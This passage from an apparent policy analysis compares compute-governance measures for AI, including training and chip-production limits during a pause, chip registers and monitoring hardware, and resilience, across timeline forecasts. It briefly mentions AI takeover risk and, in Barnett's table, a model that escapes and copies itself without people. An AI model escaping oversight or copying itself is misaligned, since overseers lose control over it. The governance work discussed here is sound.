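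The first design limits only training, which produces the shrinking catch-up times just described. The second also stops both countries from adding chips. With no growth in compute, Gan's equation gives the follower a catch-up time of about 15 months for as long as the pause lasts, more than twice the 6.89 months the agreement requires. If production were only slowed, so that compute doubled every year, the follower would still need more than nine months to catch up two years into the pause, and its catch-up time would take about three and a half years to fall to 6.89 months.

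A production limit is also hard to reverse quickly. Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, so a country that broke the agreement couldn't expand its capacity much within 15 months unless it had kept idle factories ready. However, algorithmic progress can substitute for new chips. If research kept tripling each chip's productivity every year, the window would still shrink to about seven months after two years.

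A production limit has major drawbacks, because it would restrict search engines, advertising systems and hospitals as well as AI laboratories. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also accepts that more compute could help researchers make AI safer. But the paper warns that Plan A would hold back software from about 2030 while compute grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, the accumulated chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster.

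Under Plan A, the chips built after the deal would be destroyed if the deal broke down, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Each country might control kill switches in the other's new data centres, or the data centres might be in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This would keep the benefits of extra compute during the pause and remove most of the overhang afterwards, but only if the destruction worked, whereas a production limit doesn't depend on anybody acting correctly in a crisis.

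The third design keeps the factories running and tightens the training limit on a schedule. A limit on large runs does not cover small clusters, so a country could hide a forbidden project in them. Suppose 1% of the follower's research compute escapes inspection. If that share stays the same, the number of hidden chips grows 16-fold in two years. To keep the number constant, officials would have to lower the inspection threshold until only one chip in 1,600 escaped.

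The table applies his equation to each design. The last column assumes that chip production resumes at its old rate when the pause ends.

| Design | Catch-up time if the follower cheats with all its research compute | Catch-up time if it cheats with only the uninspected compute | Takeoff after a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training only | 12 months, falling to 5.7 after two years | 25 months, falling to 17 | 6.5 months |
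| Limits on training and chip production | 15 months throughout | 35 months throughout | 18 months |
| Training limit tightened on a schedule | 12 months, falling to 5.7 | 35 months throughout | 6.5 months |

Tightening the limit works as well as a limit on chip production against a small hidden project, but it does nothing against a government that uses all its data centres for the forbidden work. The estimated times for hidden projects may be too short, because in the model any amount of compute produces progress. In reality, a project with 1% of a country's research chips might never be able to train a large enough AI model.

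Tightening the limit on training compute also widens the gap between the largest training runs companies are allowed to do and the largest their chips could support, so governments need to plan how the pause ends. AI Impacts suggests raising the limit gradually, or requiring safety tests for each large run, instead of removing the limit on a fixed date. Gloor similarly proposes letting a commission of experts authorise larger runs it judges safe. Either approach would spread the jump in training compute over a longer period, provided governments kept enforcing the limit as it rose.

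## Choosing compute measures when the forecast is uncertain

A government that chooses compute measures at the end of 2026 can't know which forecast will turn out to be right, but it can estimate how much of the uncertainty each measure covers. A measure helps only if the danger arrives inside its usable window, which runs from the end of its lead time until small groups can gather enough compute to get around it. The measure is therefore worth

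probability that the danger arrives inside the window × what the measure then achieves

### What an early and a late measure cover

Suppose a government estimates a 10% chance that the danger arrives within a year, 35% between years one and four, 15% between years four and six, and 40% later. If the chance is spread evenly within each span, it is about 11.7% a year in the second and 7.5% a year in the third. In the earlier example of a group with sixteen H100s, the gap closed after 5.5 years if algorithms improved 3x a year, and after 3.7 years if they improved 6x a year.

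A chip register that takes a year to build would cover the whole second span and a year and a half of the third:

35% + 1.5 × 7.5% ≈ 46%

A monitoring component for new circuit boards might take four years to reach most of the world's compute. It would cover only the last year and a half before the window closes, or about 11%, so it would have to achieve more than four times as much as the register to be worth the same. If the window closes after 3.7 years, the register covers about 32% and the component covers nothing.

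The probabilities are invented, but the register covers more under any forecast that gives some weight to the years before the component is ready, because the register's window includes all of the component's. Neither measure helps with the 40% chance that the danger comes after year six. Even a measure already in force today would cover only 56%.

These percentages overstate the value of the late measure, because a danger that arrives just before the window closes leaves almost no time to use the protection. On average, a danger arriving during the register's window would leave about two and a half years before the window closed, and one arriving during the component's window would leave nine months. Multiplying these times by the probabilities gives about 14 months of expected protection from the register and one month from the component. Both figures are too high if followers can copy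 the first dangerous model.

A late measure can still count if the takeoff is slow. The table includes every case in which the measure is ready before the takeoff ends, and the window closes after 5.5 years.

| Length of takeoff | Measure ready after 1 year | Measure ready after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 46% | 11% |
| 4 months | 50% | 15% |
| 18 months | 56% | 29% |
| 48 months | 56% | 56% |

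If takeoff lasts four years, lead time is no longer a reason to prefer one measure over the other, and the better choice is whichever achieves more. A government that expects a slow takeoff therefore has more reason to invest in new hardware.

### Which timelines deserve the effort

Siméon Campos, who works on AI governance, argued in 2022 that the right strategy depends on whether AGI arrives before or after 2030. He gave a 60% chance that the supply of compute would still be centralised if AGI arrived before 2030, and a 90% chance that there would be more suppliers if it arrived later. These estimates make compute rules look better on short timelines. But he also gave a 70% chance that national governments would have no strong positive effect before 2030, and advised people who expected AGI by then to concentrate on the AI companies.

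A reader replied that the two views clash because compute rules usually need government powers, and added that safety mechanisms in chips would take years to develop and spread. Campos accepted this for hardware, but answered that monitoring large training runs doesn't need new chips, and that an international agreement may depend on persuading only a few people in each government. The lead times estimated earlier support both the reader and Campos.

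Another reader doubted that companies would adopt costly safeguards before a state required them. Nvidia's conduct fits that view fairly well, since it made its tracking software mandatory for many customers only when Congress was negotiating a bill on the same subject.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives reasons for focusing on short timelines and for focusing on long ones. Short timelines deserve extra effort because fewer people will have had the chance to work on the problem, and because we can predict more accurately who will build the AI and how. Switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones is also easier than the reverse. The reasons to focus on long timelines are that some work, including some international agreements, succeeds only through a long sequence of steps, and that the Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI.

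Delaney leans towards short timelines and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI will have arrived. In the worked example, that date is about 2.7 years away, when the register would be in place but the component would not. He calls this rule very simplistic because in theory one should weigh a plan's effects across all timelines.

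Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill make the case for longer timelines in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). By leverage they mean the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be true. For work that aims to prevent an AI takeover,

impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if no takeover happens

People who favour short timelines usually compare only the first factor. Taylor and MacAskill estimated the second factor for worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and failures of collective judgement. Taylor's results were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The 2027 world scores lower than the 2035 world mainly because a sudden takeoff makes a seizure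 of power more likely. The 2045 world scores lower than the 2035 world mainly because authoritarian governments are more likely to lead.

By these figures, a measure has to reduce takeover risk by 29% or 54% more in the 2027 world than in the 2035 world to be equally valuable. Taylor and MacAskill think direct work by people who can start now may meet that condition, while funders probably have more leverage around 2035. They also say they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on a different day.

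A difference of that size hardly affects the choice between the register and the component. If every arrival after year four counted one and a half times as much, the register would score 52 and the component 17, still about three to one. The argument matters more for when to start. Taylor and MacAskill point out that delaying long-timeline work sometimes has drawbacks, and a component that should be ready in 2030 needs engineers now.

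In contrast, *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) gives early arrivals far more weight. It starts from a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. The forecast puts 15% of their total importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. tlevin then triples the weight of the first period and cuts the weight of the last to a third, because near-term risks are more neglected and easier to work on. The weights come from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. After the adjustment, the period before 2029 has 44% of the total and the period after 2036 has 13%.

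A third forecast is Kokotajlo's as of March 2026, which Toby Ord reports in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. It gives a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts will arrive during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, and 37% later. The table applies the window that closes after 5.5 years to each forecast. The calculation starts at the end of 2026, counts the current term as two more years, and spreads each probability evenly over its period.

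| Forecast | Ready after 1 year | Ready after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 46% | 11% |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 45% | 13% |
| Greenblatt | 29% | 9% |
| Greenblatt with tlevin's weights | 43% | 9% |

The register covers three to five times as much as the component in every row. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, which would lower the component's share further.

Ord thinks everyone should plan with a broad distribution. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He sees only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so he estimates that a project that takes five years to produce results keeps 80% of its expected value. That reasoning suits a book or a new research field, but not a compute rule that works only for a limited time. If the danger arrives in 2038, a component that was ready in 2030 and outdated by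 mid-2032 will be of little use against small groups.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Barnett argues for early action because of what governments could lose by waiting. He lists fifteen developments that could make the international training limits described earlier much harder or impossible to achieve, and rates how reversible each one is.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
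|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training limits | | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach needs far less compute, or relies on inference |
| Dangerous models | | | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; one escapes that can run and copy itself without people |
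| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; nobody is willing to enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states, or the US and China go to war | |

According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen developments can lead directly to somebody training a catastrophically dangerous model. One of the eight is states refusing to let others verify their compliance. A later government could reverse that refusal, but it could not undo the training of a model that the refusal had made possible.

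Barnett also argues that nobody will be able to foresee the points of no return. No one knows how many untracked chips are too many, what a model will be able to do once it is trained, or how to tell whether a model could start an intelligence explosion by itself. He therefore recommends acting early instead of waiting for clearer signals. Ord reaches a similar view from the forecasts. He expects the uncertainty about timing to last until the events arrive, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible.

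In the worked example, a register takes one year to set up, so a government that first waits three years for better evidence has it ready after four. Waiting reduces the register's coverage from 46% to 11%, or to nothing if the window closes after 3.7 years. On the first set of figures, starting now is worthwhile if three extra years of the register cost less than about a third (46% − 11% = 35%) of what it would achieve when needed. This comparison leaves out the value of anything the government might learn while waiting, such as strong evidence that the danger was decades away.

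Keeping the option to restrain AI also costs less than using it. Governments can abolish a register in a day, whereas finding chips that have already scattered is difficult. Barnett's recommendations for now don't include a halt to AI development. He wants governments to:

- track existing chips, and require location mechanisms in the next generation
- keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept verification
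- pay for research on monitoring that can tell training from inference
- require AI companies to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect whistleblowers
- exchange information about data centres and AI progress with rival states

He would also consider inspectors who work permanently at AI companies, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants.

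### What early rules cost

Barnett describes the costs of these steps as relatively small. That is true of reporting and of the Chip Security Act, which would cost the government little, but less clearly true of some other steps. He suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and letting them rent computing time instead. This would keep chips in places that officials can monitor, but it would make universities and start-ups depend even more on the few companies that own most of the world's AI compute. His location mechanisms would also have to stay on permanently, and a chip whose location couldn't be verified would stop working. Whoever ran those checks could disable other people's computers.

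Surveillance would have to expand as algorithms improved. In the earlier example, 40,000 H100-equivalents could train a dangerous model in a year. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, about 95 would be enough after 5.5 years, and they would fit in a dozen servers. Inspectors who had once visited a few giant data centres would then have to visit ordinary university departments. If developers learned to train models across many small clusters, Barnett thinks internet providers might have to look for suspicious traffic, or intelligence agencies might have to search for hidden projects. Restrictions on research could mean tracking and regularly interviewing researchers.

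In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this escalation. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and they oppose nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They argue that such policies need "increasingly draconian measures" as training gets cheaper. The policies also reduce the number of outside researchers who can study the most advanced systems and leave fewer companies in the market, so that one flaw in a widely used model exposes everyone who relies on it.

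Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that a rule needs stronger justification when it is meant to prevent harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. Barnett's training limit would meet the first two criteria. The essay's main precedent is encryption. The US government once treated encryption software as an export-controlled weapon, proposed mandatory backdoors for the police, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

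An early rule may also suit a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Ord gives American controls on chip exports as an example. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the controls will have kept advanced chips from China when it mattered. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped China get ahead. According to Ord, the White House considered this risk but was focused on shorter timelines.

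Ord also worries that people who warn about AI will lose credibility if the years they name pass without incident. A compute rule passed because of a 2027 forecast could lose support in 2028, when the danger might still be three years away. Fixed review dates would let legislators correct a rule that no longer fitted, but would also give lobbyists regular chances to weaken it.

### Resilience instead of control

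Narayanan and Kapoor would prioritise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Defences against cyber attacks include paying people to report software flaws and using AI to test the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. Defences against biological attacks include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI, and however the attacker obtained it. They point out that free tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and that defenders came to rely on them, though only after a period when teenagers could take down major websites.

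Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. That delay lasts until a large developer outside the rules matches the leader and publishes its model, while the windows of 3.7 and 5.5 years last until a small group can train such a model itself. If Chinese developers keep releasing their best models about half a year behind the leaders, the shorter figure is the relevant one, and chip rules that don't cover those developers gain very little time.

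Resilience also takes a long time to build, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government isn't good at these things. But it remains useful when training gets cheaper. In the worked example, defences that take four years to build and are then kept up to date would cover 15% + 40% = 55% of the probability, more than the register's 46%. Together, the two would cover 90%, all but the first year, with the register restraining small groups while others build the defences. Narayanan warns in a set of slides that nonproliferation makes the eventual shock more sudden, which is a good reason to use the delay to build defences.

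Resilience is less effective against AI that its developers can't control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, and they accept that some of their measures, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

They would also reject the probabilities in the worked example, because AI catastrophes have no record like the one insurers use to price car accidents, and experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview, Ord says that a related habit, choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one with the most impact, is a mistake.

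Narayanan and Kapoor, like Barnett, support transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree. They disagree with Barnett mainly over licences, bans on training and limits on open models. Governments could prepare for these measures without adopting them yet.

### Measures for each case

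A reader of Delaney's post suggested comparing concrete interventions, including compute governance, across different timelines. The table does this for compute measures and adds takeoff speed. Timelines are short if the danger arrives within four years and long if it takes more than ten. A takeoff is fast if it lasts less than six months and slow if it lasts more than 18. A fast takeoff could happen without a software explosion if developers suddenly used chips that had accumulated during a pause.

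Some rows are more likely than others. Taylor and MacAskill expect short timelines to go with fast takeoffs, because AI will probably automate software research before it automates chip production, which is slower to expand. On long timelines, the small group's window will usually have closed, so the measures in the last two rows mostly concern the largest owners of compute.

| Timeline and takeoff | Progress still needs more chips | Software explosion on existing chips |
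|---|---|---|
| Short, fast | Licences for large training runs and orders to cloud companies, if the legal powers already exist | Auditors already inside the leading companies, and legal power to limit the compute used for capability research |
| Short, slow | Reports and a chip register first, then limits on new chips and experiment compute | Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which officials adjust as models improve; limits on new chips in support |
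| Long, fast | Limits on chip production during a pause, and a gradual rise in training limits after it | Shutdown mechanisms that engineers have tested in advance, inspection of the largest sites, and resilience |
| Long, slow | Mechanisms inside chips, verified international agreements, and training thresholds that fall as algorithms improve | Verified limits on how data centres use compute, some restrictions on research, and resilience against what small clusters can do |
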